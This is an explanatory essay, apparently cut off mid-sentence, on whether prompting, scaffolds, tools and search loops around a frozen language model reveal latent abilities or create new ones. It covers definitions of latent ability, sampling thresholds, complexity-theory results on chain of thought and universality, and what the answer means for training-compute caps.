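# Do methods that leave an AI model's weights unchanged reveal existing abilities or create new ones?

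## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it through a long and costly computation that sets the billions of numbers inside it. The trained model can answer questions, write code or work through a proof. People can then get much better results from the same model by rewording the request, letting it call other programs, giving it more tries or checking its output. Researchers disagree about whether to describe this improvement as bringing out abilities the model gained in training or as creating new ones.

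A 2023 result on the cap set problem illustrates the disagreement. The problem asks for the largest collection of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Codey, a Google model for writing computer code, did not make progress on it from a single request. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the model "by no means" produced the program that mattered immediately. Researchers at Google DeepMind left Codey unchanged and built a system around it, FunSearch, which repeatedly requested programs, scored them automatically and put the best ones into the next request. One of these programs eventually constructed a larger collection of this kind than any published for a grid of the same dimension. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, argue that such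 a result must be new, because a model cannot retrieve from its training data an answer better than the best one known.

Codey's weights did not change between the first request and the last, so perhaps it could already produce the answer and repeated requests simply brought it out. The result also depended on a scoring program with an exact test of success, a great deal of computation, and the researchers, who wrote the outline of the program and left Codey only the critical part to fill in. Romera-Paredes and colleagues modestly describe the model as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". The human contribution is easy to underrate too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts working with AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system of the same kind. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would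 steer it towards valid solutions.

### Weights, training and inference

A model's weights are the numbers stored inside it. To process a text, the software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns these into lists of numbers. It puts the lists through a long, fixed series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, in which the weights determine how much each quantity counts. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

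Training is the process that sets the weights. At the start, the weights are close to random, and so are the predictions. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text in a stage called pretraining. They usually then train the model further, on examples of good answers or with rewards for answers that pass a check. This later training is shorter but also changes the weights.

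Inference means running the finished model, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes training a network, freezing it, and then interrogating "a rigid object". A chatbot can still use a name or correction that the user gave ten minutes earlier, because the software sends the earlier part of the conversation back through the model with every new message. Deleting the conversation leaves no trace of it in the model. According to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the current generation of models is largely static because a model whose weights keep changing often gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones.

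When the weights are frozen, the same input always gives the same probabilities. The answers can still differ because the software draws tokens at random, so an unlikely response will occasionally appear if someone asks often enough. Beyond asking repeatedly, people can improve a frozen model's results only by changing the input text or deciding how to use the output text, which includes feeding it back to the model.

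### Frozen-weight methods

A frozen-weight method improves a model's results without changing its weights. Prompting, which means wording the request carefully, needs the fewest resources. Someone who wants a list of dates in an unusual format can paste three converted dates above the rest, and the model will usually continue the pattern. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classifies prompting as producing no new version of the weights and no stored change to them.

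A model can also reason at length, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model does not have to get from question to answer in one go. He counts this among the main differences between current systems and the chatbots of three years ago, since more of the computation now happens when someone asks the question. Reasoning at length is not a perfect example of a method that leaves the weights unchanged. Writing more does not change them, but Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning (training by reward), which does change them, with making models benefit so much from writing more.

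Tools are other programs that the model can call. For example, if asked for the seventh digit of 23/145, an early ChatGPT would have guessed, whereas a current system passes the division to software that can do arithmetic. The model has to recognise that the question calls for a calculation, but the software produces the digit.

Memory here means notes stored outside the model. A coding assistant can record on Monday that a repair failed, and on Tuesday the surrounding software puts that note back into the prompt. Repeated attempts are a cruder method, in which a user sends the same question many times and keeps the most common answer or one that passes a test. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests for a function can request fifty versions of it and test each one.

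The ordinary software that arranges all this is called the scaffold, or harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes it as controlling what information the system stores, retrieves, presents and validates. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) treat a scaffold as software that repeatedly calls a fixed model, keeps track of the current state and uses earlier answers to choose later questions. A scaffold may be a few lines of code, or it may coordinate several copies of a model, with one writing a proof, a second checking it and a third reviewing the second's check. A model can also write the scaffold. In the experiments in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model builds one for a weaker model whose weights stay fixed, so some of the resulting system's ability may have come from the stronger model.

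FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are search loops, the most elaborate kind of scaffold. A search loop needs an evaluator, which is a program or procedure outside the model that scores or checks the model's output. Evaluators are useful because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Drawing up a school timetable is hard, but a short program can count the clashes in a finished one. For mathematical proofs, the evaluator can be Lean, a system that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows.

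*FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes how such a loop runs. The user supplies an evaluator, which runs and scores programs, and a starting program, which goes into a pool. In each round, the system puts some programs from the pool into a prompt, the model writes new ones that build on them, the evaluator scores these, and the best go back into the pool. The evaluator determines which programs count as better, so it matters a lot who writes it. With AlphaEvolve, the user typically does, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

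Some methods applied to a finished model change its weights, and the literature often groups them with methods that don't. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys tools, prompting, scaffolds, solution selection and data generation under the name "post-training enhancements". One of its examples is fine-tuning a model to use a web browser. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training, so it is not a frozen-weight method. Search systems also include both kinds. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, where discovery happens entirely at inference, with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the particular problem.

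### Two views of the improvement

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. On the first view, frozen-weight methods only ever do this, just as a quiet room and plenty of scrap paper can help a student do better in an exam without teaching them the subject. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. A clever prompt therefore draws out a good response the model could already give, and a thousand attempts can turn up one it rarely gives. A scaffold can arrange the model's outputs and discard the bad ones, but it can only use what the model produces.

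According to *SIA* (2026), the harness shapes how a system searches, while changes to the weights alter what the model knows. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) presents the strictest version of this view, in which the weights set a ceiling that is "impassable by scaffolding alone" and only changing the weights can move it. This stricter claim is still a hypothesis. The decisive experiment would hold the weights fixed and vary the scaffold, and the paper acknowledges that its data do not amount to such an experiment.

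People who hold this view can also cite a warning from Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. The paper is mainly about training that follows pretraining, which changes the weights, but the warning also applies to methods that leave them unchanged. Some outputs hardly ever appear when a user asks once but do appear when the user asks many times. A method that makes these outputs common can raise test scores a great deal, and people may then mistake a rare ability for a new one.

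The second view considers the whole system. Most people can multiply numbers with pencil and paper that they could never multiply in their heads, and it would be odd to say that the pencil revealed a hidden talent for mental arithmetic. Similarly, a model may be able to carry out each step of a task but not the whole task. In that case, the software that joins the steps together supplies something the model lacked. Gai and colleagues make this argument in general form and conclude that a harness gives a model "a profound gain in representational power", which means, roughly, that the model and harness together can carry out computations that the model cannot carry out in a single run.

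The other part of the case for creation is that these methods can supply new information. A search engine can return this morning's news, and an evaluator's score can show which of two untried programs works better. Neither fact was in the weights, and a task may depend on either. Li and Liu likewise say that search, tools and interaction with an environment can let a system reach results that ordinary sampling from the model would not reliably reach. Discoveries also support the case, since training cannot have stored a cap set that nobody had found. But this shows only that the answer was new, and someone who believes these methods elicit existing abilities can accept that without accepting that the ability to find the answer was new.

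Both sides accept that the weights stay the same and that the system gets results which a single request does not. They disagree about whether the weights limit every system that anyone could build around them, and whether that limit is low enough to matter in practice. Showing that a frozen model did better inside a scaffold doesn't settle this, because even a large improvement could come from revealing an ability the model already had. Experimenters often freeze the model only so that they can attribute the gain to the scaffold. *DarwinX* (2026) describes freezing as "a methodological control, not a claim about where capability should come from". The answer may also differ between methods. Rewording a question adds very little from outside the model, while connecting the model to a laboratory instrument might add a lot.

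### Why the answer matters for a training cap

Much of the effort to govern advanced AI focuses on the model. According to Goemans and colleagues, this approach rests on the assumption that what a model can do depends mainly on the computation and data used to train it. Training is also convenient to regulate, because the largest training runs cost so much that only a few companies can carry them out. A training cap, for example, forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.

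Scaffolds are much harder to keep track of. Building a complicated one takes skill and some money for inference, but it costs far less than training a leading model. Once someone has published the method, others can copy it freely. Davidson and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that a wide range of people and organisations could enhance the most advanced models.

If frozen-weight methods only reveal abilities a model already has, a training cap seems to limit everything that anyone can later build on the models it allows. If the methods create new abilities, the cap may not limit what people build, because a model that complies with it could become part of a system with the abilities the cap was meant to prevent.

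## What "latent" and "new" can mean

People who think that frozen-weight methods only reveal abilities call those abilities latent, meaning that they are present in the weights but do not show under ordinary use. "Present" might mean that the model has some chance, however small, of producing the right output, that this chance is above a stated figure, or that someone could get the output with a stated amount of computing, information and human help. The same experiment can count as revealing an ability under one of these readings and creating it under another.

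### Any chance above zero

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, one after another. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) writes this as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}),$$

where x is the prompt, y is the text, y_k is its k-th token and θ stands for the weights. The last step of the calculation, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each token's raw score and divides by the total. Since e to any power is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and so no text does either. On the weakest reading, then, every program and proof short enough for the model to write is latent in it.

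The same is true of a typist who picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that this typist produces one particular program of 100 tokens is (1/50,000)^100, or about 10^-470. A billion such typists, each making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, would have made fewer than 10^36 attempts. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes an imaginary model of this kind, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random. UNIFORM could match any answer that a real model gives, but Harding and Sharadin think it has almost no abilities.

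The typist's odds are a little better than this because most tasks have many correct programs. If a program has ten variables and each could have any of a thousand names, renaming alone gives about 10^30 versions, which raises the chance to about 10^-440. The typist would have a one-in-a-million chance only if there were about 10^464 correct programs.

The chance of producing a text can also fall to exactly zero. Some sampling software draws only from the few most likely tokens at each step, so a text containing an excluded token cannot appear. Changing the setting makes the text possible again. On the weakest reading, an ability would therefore be able to come and go with a software setting while the weights stay the same.

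Nobody defends this reading explicitly, but researchers can end up relying on it when they count successes over many attempts. They often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows, for any p above zero. If every answer in a mathematics test is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone guessing at random gets about one answer in a thousand right, but with 5,000 guesses per question will hit the right number on more than 99% of the questions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects to the measure on these grounds and proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. With τ at 10%, the guesser scores roughly zero. The objection has much less force for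 long programs, because random guessing would almost never produce a correct one. A model that writes a correct 100-token program once in a thousand attempts is doing far better than random typing would.

### A chance above a threshold

One fix is to require more than a negligible chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by the model's probability of solving them in a single attempt. Problems below about 0.023 form the Null Set, which the model counts as unable to solve, those at 0.125 or above form the Feasible Set, which it counts as able to solve, and those in between are Transitional.

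The lower figure, about 3/128 or 0.023, comes from the case where 128 attempts at a problem all fail. The true probability of success may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be higher than this figure, because a run of 128 failures would then happen less than 5% of the time. The upper figure, one in eight, is the probability at which eight attempts produce one correct answer on average. Wang and colleagues treat eight as a standard number of attempts to run in parallel.

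The arithmetic does not fully support the labels. A problem with a success probability of 0.02 falls in the Null Set, where Wang and colleagues call success "effectively a zero-probability event". Yet 128 attempts at that problem would produce at least one correct answer about 92% of the time. At the upper threshold, where a problem counts as feasible, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. The lower threshold would have been 0.0003 if Wang and colleagues had based it on 10,000 attempts instead of 128. This matters for search loops, which make many attempts. A problem that a model solves once in 400 tries is out of reach for someone chatting with it, but may be easy for a loop with a good evaluator.

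An example from Wang and colleagues shows how sharply a threshold can divide similar cases. A task has five steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, which puts the task in the Null Set. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the probability of completing the task rises to 0.168, and the task becomes feasible. Wang and colleagues raise the step probabilities by training and count the result as a new capability.

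A better prompt might raise the probability that a model writes a given program as much as changing its weights would. Whether the prompt has created a capability depends on which input sets the baseline, since the same weights give a program different probabilities after different inputs. If the baseline is a plainly worded question, prompts often create capabilities. If the baseline can be any prompt, almost every capability is latent, because a user can paste the finished program into the prompt and ask for a copy.

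The right threshold also varies with the task. A baseball player who gets a hit three times in ten is very good, but a pilot has to land safely almost every time. Harding and Sharadin note that a single instance of a harmful output, such as hate speech, may be enough to cause concern. Philosophers of human ability haven't specified a threshold either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), Romy Jaster's account requires a person to succeed in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which she intends to act. Someone still has to decide what proportion is sufficient and which situations are relevant, which for a language model means choosing the threshold and the prompt.

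### Reachable within a budget

A third reading makes these choices explicit. An output is latent if someone could get it from the model, with the weights unchanged, within a stated budget of computing, information and human help. The limit on computing rules out outputs that random typing would eventually produce, and the limit on information rules out pasting the answer into the prompt. The limit on human help rules out cases where an expert discards the model's bad lines and suggests what to try next until the program is really her own work.

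A budget also lets us define a model's capability ceiling as the most that its weights can achieve under any frozen-weight method within that budget. The same model has a much higher ceiling for a laboratory with a data centre, an exact scoring program and a mathematician free for six months than for a member of the public with one request. The experts who spent months steering AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions were therefore part of its budget, although they are easy to leave out when the budget is measured only in computing.

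Nobody can measure such a ceiling directly. If any method produces an output, that output is reachable, but if every method tried so far has failed, an untried one might still work. Measured abilities are therefore lower bounds on what the weights allow.

A more awkward weakness of this reading is that it does not separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the budget. If the budget includes a calculator, long multiplication counts as latent in any model that can enter the numbers. One remedy is to give the same budget to a much weaker model, or to a program that makes random changes, and see how much of the result remains.

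### Ability as success when trying

Philosophers have an older way of separating an ability from its use. On the conditional analysis, a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. This explains how someone sitting in a chair can have the ability to walk.

Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to language models. By their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of examples whenever it tries. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. A model counts as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task, which doesn't require the model to want anything.

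One test they suggest is to change the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. Now suppose the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model was not trying to add. An evaluator following their procedure discards outputs like this and counts successes among the rest. By their definition, the model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up this definition.

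The account fits many ordinary cases of elicitation. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. Turning up the light improves his performance without making him a better judge of vases. In a case from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model is tested on whether it can follow another person's mistaken belief. It cannot answer in the required format, but the probabilities it gives to the possible answers may still show that it has the ability.

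It is less clear that every prompt works like better lighting. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in the prompt help get the model to try the intended task, whereas asking it to reason in steps makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. They treat both as ways of eliciting an existing ability. But written steps could equally be compared to pencil and paper in multiplication, and Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't settle which comparison is better.

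The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a well-known objection to the conditional analysis. He imagines that he has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose to. The conditional is true, yet he seems to lack the ability to take one.

Harding and Sharadin accept that their account faces a version of this problem. Suppose that training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. To fix this, they require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as that action. This answers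 the objection, but it makes ability depend on output probability again and leaves open how much probability is enough. The difficulty also applies to discovery, since a model may hardly ever try the approach that would work.

### The model and the system around it

A chess player with a pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers in seconds. Without it she could only guess. Because a guess could be right, the skill was latent in her on the weakest reading, but it is new by any sensible threshold. On the budget reading, the answer depends on whether the budget includes the calculator. These verdicts are less informative than the fact that the calculator would do the same for almost anyone and doesn't improve her chess.

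The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. A racquet would let her do something she cannot do at the moment, but a beginner with the same racquet would still serve badly, so most of the ability is in the player. Swapping the user is a rough test of whether an ability lies mostly in the user or in the tool. Researchers can run the same test on a scaffold by putting a different model inside it.

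The contributions are more evenly mixed when someone follows a recipe to make their first soufflé. The recipe supplies the quantities and the order of the steps, while the cook measures the ingredients and folds in the egg whites, which is easy to get wrong. A recipe that says only to make a light batter and bake it until it rises leaves most of the skill to the cook, while one with forty precise steps leaves much less.

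One useful test of a scaffold is whether its author could have written it without being able to do the task. Anyone can tell a model to work step by step and check each step, but only someone who already has a good part of a proof can write a prompt that names the key lemma. Unlike the cook, who may learn the recipe after a few soufflés, a frozen model needs its instructions in the prompt every time.

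The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Two exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities. So do two copies of a model with the same weights, even if one runs inside AlphaEvolve and the other in a customer service chatbot, so no method that leaves the weights unchanged can add a narrow ability. Because this is true by definition, it doesn't settle the debate in favor of the elicitation view, and it doesn't limit the wide abilities that people can build around those weights.

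A system can also have fewer abilities than the model inside it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model keeps the ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack it.

Harding and Sharadin describe the choice of where a model ends as "largely conventional". They identify the model with the function that its weights compute, and treat prompts and sampling software as conditions it runs under. But they also say that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may reasonably count as part of the model, and that an especially complex scaffold creates "a new model". On this view, rewording a question reveals an existing ability, whereas FunSearch could plausibly count as a new model with its own abilities. They do not say how complex a scaffold must be to create a new model.

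### New results and new capabilities

When a computer multiplies two random twenty-digit numbers, it almost certainly produces a result that nobody has calculated before, but it uses an ability it already had. Conversely, a model that begins to solve textbook exercises it always used to fail has a new capability, even though the answers were already in the back of the book.

A capability covers a range of tasks, so a single success or failure is limited evidence of whether a model has it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar tasks, and treats one failed question as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The philosopher Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. Few people would say that he has the ability to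 hit the bull.

Suppose a search loop finds a record-breaking cap set in one dimension but not in the next. Luck alone is a poor explanation for even one success, because programs that construct such a set are an extremely small fraction of possible programs. Kenny's darts player is therefore not a very good comparison, since even a bad player occasionally hits the bullseye by luck. A record also rules out memorised answers, which can make scores on ordinary tests misleading. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published collection of cause-and-effect questions, so its good score on them was weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

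The record is therefore good evidence that the system had a real chance of solving that problem. It does not show how often the same search would succeed if repeated, or whether the system can find records in general. The failure in the next dimension is just as hard to interpret, because the existing record there may already be the best possible. A fairer test would run the search many times, count the successes, and include problems whose answers the testers know but the model has not seen.

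### How the choice of reading changes the answer

Suppose a model writes a correct program for some task once in 400 attempts, but succeeds almost every time inside a scaffold that runs tests and returns the error messages. Whether the scaffold elicited or created the ability depends on the threshold for already having it. If any chance above zero is enough, the scaffold only elicited the ability, but the same would be true of a scaffold around the random typist. Under the thresholds of Wang and colleagues, one success in 400 puts the task in the Null Set, so the scaffold created the ability. If the threshold were one in a thousand, the scaffold would have elicited it.

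On the budget reading, the answer depends on what else the user has. Someone who can afford 2,000 attempts and already has a reliable set of tests would find a correct program more than 99% of the time without the scaffold, so the scaffold mainly saves them money. A user without the tests might have a correct program among the attempts but be unable to tell which one it is, so the tests give that user something that more attempts would not.

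The budget reading is also the most useful one for a training cap. A dangerous ability that was already latent in a permitted model should still worry a regulator if a small company can bring it out in a week. The cap may still keep a new ability out of most people's hands if producing it takes a billion dollars of inference and a team of specialists.

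## What theory says a fixed model can compute

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the calculation for a token can use information from earlier tokens, and the next layer works on the result. A model with 100 layers does this 100 times before it chooses its next token, however hard the question is. Training sets the weights inside the layers but adds no layers, so a limit that comes from the number of layers applies to every possible set of weights. If a method that leaves the weights unchanged gets a model past such a limit, it has done something that training the model to answer in one pass could not do.

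### Answering at once and answering in steps

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and writes down a long list of swaps. A person can find the ball by updating its position after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately must do all the tracking within its layers. It can use fewer rounds by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

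*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies what changes when a model can write intermediate steps first. Earlier proofs had shown that without such steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Following the cups through any number of swaps is outside this class, and so is deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, provided that certain conjectures in complexity theory are true. Most specialists believe these conjectures, but nobody has proved them.

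The benefit of writing depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. If it grows only as the logarithm of n, which means about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, the model gains very little. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can follow the cups or do any other task that needs only a fixed number of internal states. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal get these results from a general relationship:

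$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before it answers. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a simple theoretical computer can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE(t(n) + log n) is the set it can solve with about t(n) + log n units of memory. A computation of a thousand steps therefore needs roughly a thousand tokens.

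The proof uses weights chosen to suit each problem and doesn't show that any trained model has them. It also assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets one token's calculation draw on others) and a small change to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a separate proof for models with limited numerical precision. It shows that written steps let a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

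People who hold the elicitation view can accept all this and still say the longer answer was latent in the weights, since the model writes every step itself. But then they can't use what the model does in a single pass to measure what the weights allow.

### Running any program

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that if such a model always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of possible states. The same is true of a laptop, because its memory is finite, but a laptop with unlimited extra storage could run any program. Schuurmans shows that a frozen language model with unlimited extra storage could do so too.

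Schuurmans's proof uses a Turing machine, a theoretical computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time and a table of rules. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Schuurmans chose a machine called U₁₅,₂, which has 15 states and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. It is universal, meaning that with the right starting tape it can carry out any computation a computer can.

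He wrote a prompt for each of the 15 states and stored these prompts in an outside memory along with the tape. The language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, then acts as the processor in a repeating cycle:

1. Ordinary software fetches the prompt for the current state and pastes in the symbol under the head.
2. The model receives the prompt, which contains worked examples and the correct output for each symbol, and returns the output that fits the symbol. In state A with a 0 under the head, for instance, the output means "write 0, move right, go to state B".
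3. The software finds these instructions by simple pattern matching and updates the tape, the head's position and the state.
4. The cycle starts again, unless the new instruction is to halt.

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 cases, but one state treats both symbols alike, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the correct output every time. With its randomness switched off, the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, so these 29 checks prove the simulation is correct however long it runs.

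The proof assumes that the memory can grow without limit and that the hardware never makes a mistake. The behaviour was also brittle, as some other models failed and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if X, then Y, otherwise Z".

Another weakness is that the software does part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) therefore removes the outside memory. Its system shows the model a small window at the front of a long string, adds the model's output to the end and slides the window along, so the model later reads what it wrote. With a single fixed prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to run U₁₅,₂ in this way. The process is extremely slow, since moving the head one place to the right on a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + n +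 1 steps, or nearly a billion for 1,000 symbols.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar theorem about prompts. They design a single transformer that can calculate any function a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program in a tiny language, with instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump to another instruction if this cell holds 0". The transformer executes the program by writing out each step. This is fairly efficient, because a computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most about t log t written steps. But Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand and assume exact arithmetic and simplified attention.

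### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give the main theoretical result on the other side. It concerns what happens inside a layer when someone puts extra material in front of the text that the model is working on. For each position, attention gives every visible token a score s_j and converts the scores into shares with softmax, as in the choice of the next token:

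$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}.$$

The layer then takes an average of information from the tokens, in which each token counts according to its share. If a prefix takes a total share λ, then 1 − λ remains for the original text, and each of its tokens keeps the same fraction of its old share:

$$a'_j=(1-\lambda)\,a_j.$$

Suppose three tokens have 60%, 30% and 10% of a layer's attention, and a prefix takes half of the total. The shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first token still counts twice as much as the second. The prefix also adds its own information, which shifts the layer's output. Changing the weights is more powerful because it can make the third token count more than the first.

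The proof covers prefix-tuning, which places specially chosen lists of numbers at the start of every layer. Any typed prompt has an equivalent prefix, so the limit applies to ordinary prompts too. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can elicit skills from pretraining, or combine them to solve similar new tasks, but cannot teach a model a completely new task that needs a different pattern of attention. They also found that adjusting equally many numbers inside the model could be enough to learn such a task, so the prefix's small size doesn't explain the failure.

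This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the fixed ratios hold only within one layer. A prefix in a lower layer changes the information that reaches higher layers, so those layers can give the tokens quite different scores. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found in experiments that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more. It still found that prefix-tuning performed badly, but it looks for a cause other than the fixed ratios. The proof also assumes that the original text stays the same, but a model that reasons at length or calls a search engine adds new text with its own scores.

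Petrov and colleagues later proved a positive result in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). According to a survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the paper shows that a frozen transformer with one attention head per layer can approximate any continuous function if it has the right prefix and enough layers. The survey lists discrete functions as an open question, which is a serious gap for language because text consists of discrete tokens. The positive result is consistent with the earlier one because it depends on particular weights, which training isn't guaranteed to produce.

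Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) identify a different kind of limit in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained model as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks and uses the prompt to infer which one it faces. For example, a perfect predictor trained equally on coins of every possible bias will assign a high probability to heads after a prompt with 90 heads and 10 tails. But no sequence of heads and tails can make it predict as if the coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with nothing in between likely. They conclude that some limits of prompting can only be overcome by changing the weights.

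### From universality to capability

If a frozen model can run any program, it can run one that plays chess better than any human. This does not show that the right scaffold can give the model any ability, because someone has to supply the chess program, and the program would play just as well on an ordinary computer. In Schuurmans's system, the prompt already contains both possible outputs and the model only has to choose between them, so one line of ordinary code could replace its 540 billion weights.

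Very simple systems can be universal too. Schuurmans mentions Rule 110, which acts on a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, so the entire rule fits in a table with eight entries. Given a suitable starting pattern, which has to repeat forever in both directions, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, including those needed to play chess, but we wouldn't normally say that the table itself can play chess.

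Even an untrained model can be universal in a related sense. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function that doesn't vary too abruptly, given the right soft prompt (lists of numbers in place of words). The prompt holds sample points of the function and its values there. For a new point, attention averages the stored values, giving more influence to samples near that point. All the knowledge of the function comes from the prompt, which may have to be very long. For a fairly smooth function on a ten-dimensional space, their formula implies that halving the guaranteed error takes a prompt about 64 times as long.

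Ordinary methods of finding a prefix can get very little out of an untrained model. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tuned a prefix for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random weights, the result was barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Universality therefore cannot explain why a trained model is so much more useful than a random one.

The theorems count against the strictest version of the elicitation view, which holds that the weights set a limit no scaffold can exceed. If a model reliably follows a few simple rules, a scaffold that supplies a program and enough memory can use it to compute any computable result. Someone could defend the strict view by requiring the model to find the program itself. Universality wouldn't help the model do that, because proving that a suitable prompt exists doesn't make it easier to find. With a vocabulary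 of 50,000 tokens, choosing one particular prompt of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits of information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. The information has to come from training, a person or some kind of search.

### The arithmetic of checking in stages

Suppose a program has five parts and a frozen model gets each part right once in 100 attempts. If the parts are independent, the model gets all five right with probability (1/100)⁵, so someone who can test only the finished program should expect to need about ten billion attempts.

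Now suppose that an evaluator can test each part on its own, and that the scaffold keeps a part once it passes. The first part takes 100 attempts on average, and so does each of the others, which makes about 500 in total. These attempts are also shorter, since the model writes one part at a time. In general, if the chances of success are p₁ to p₅, the expected numbers of attempts are

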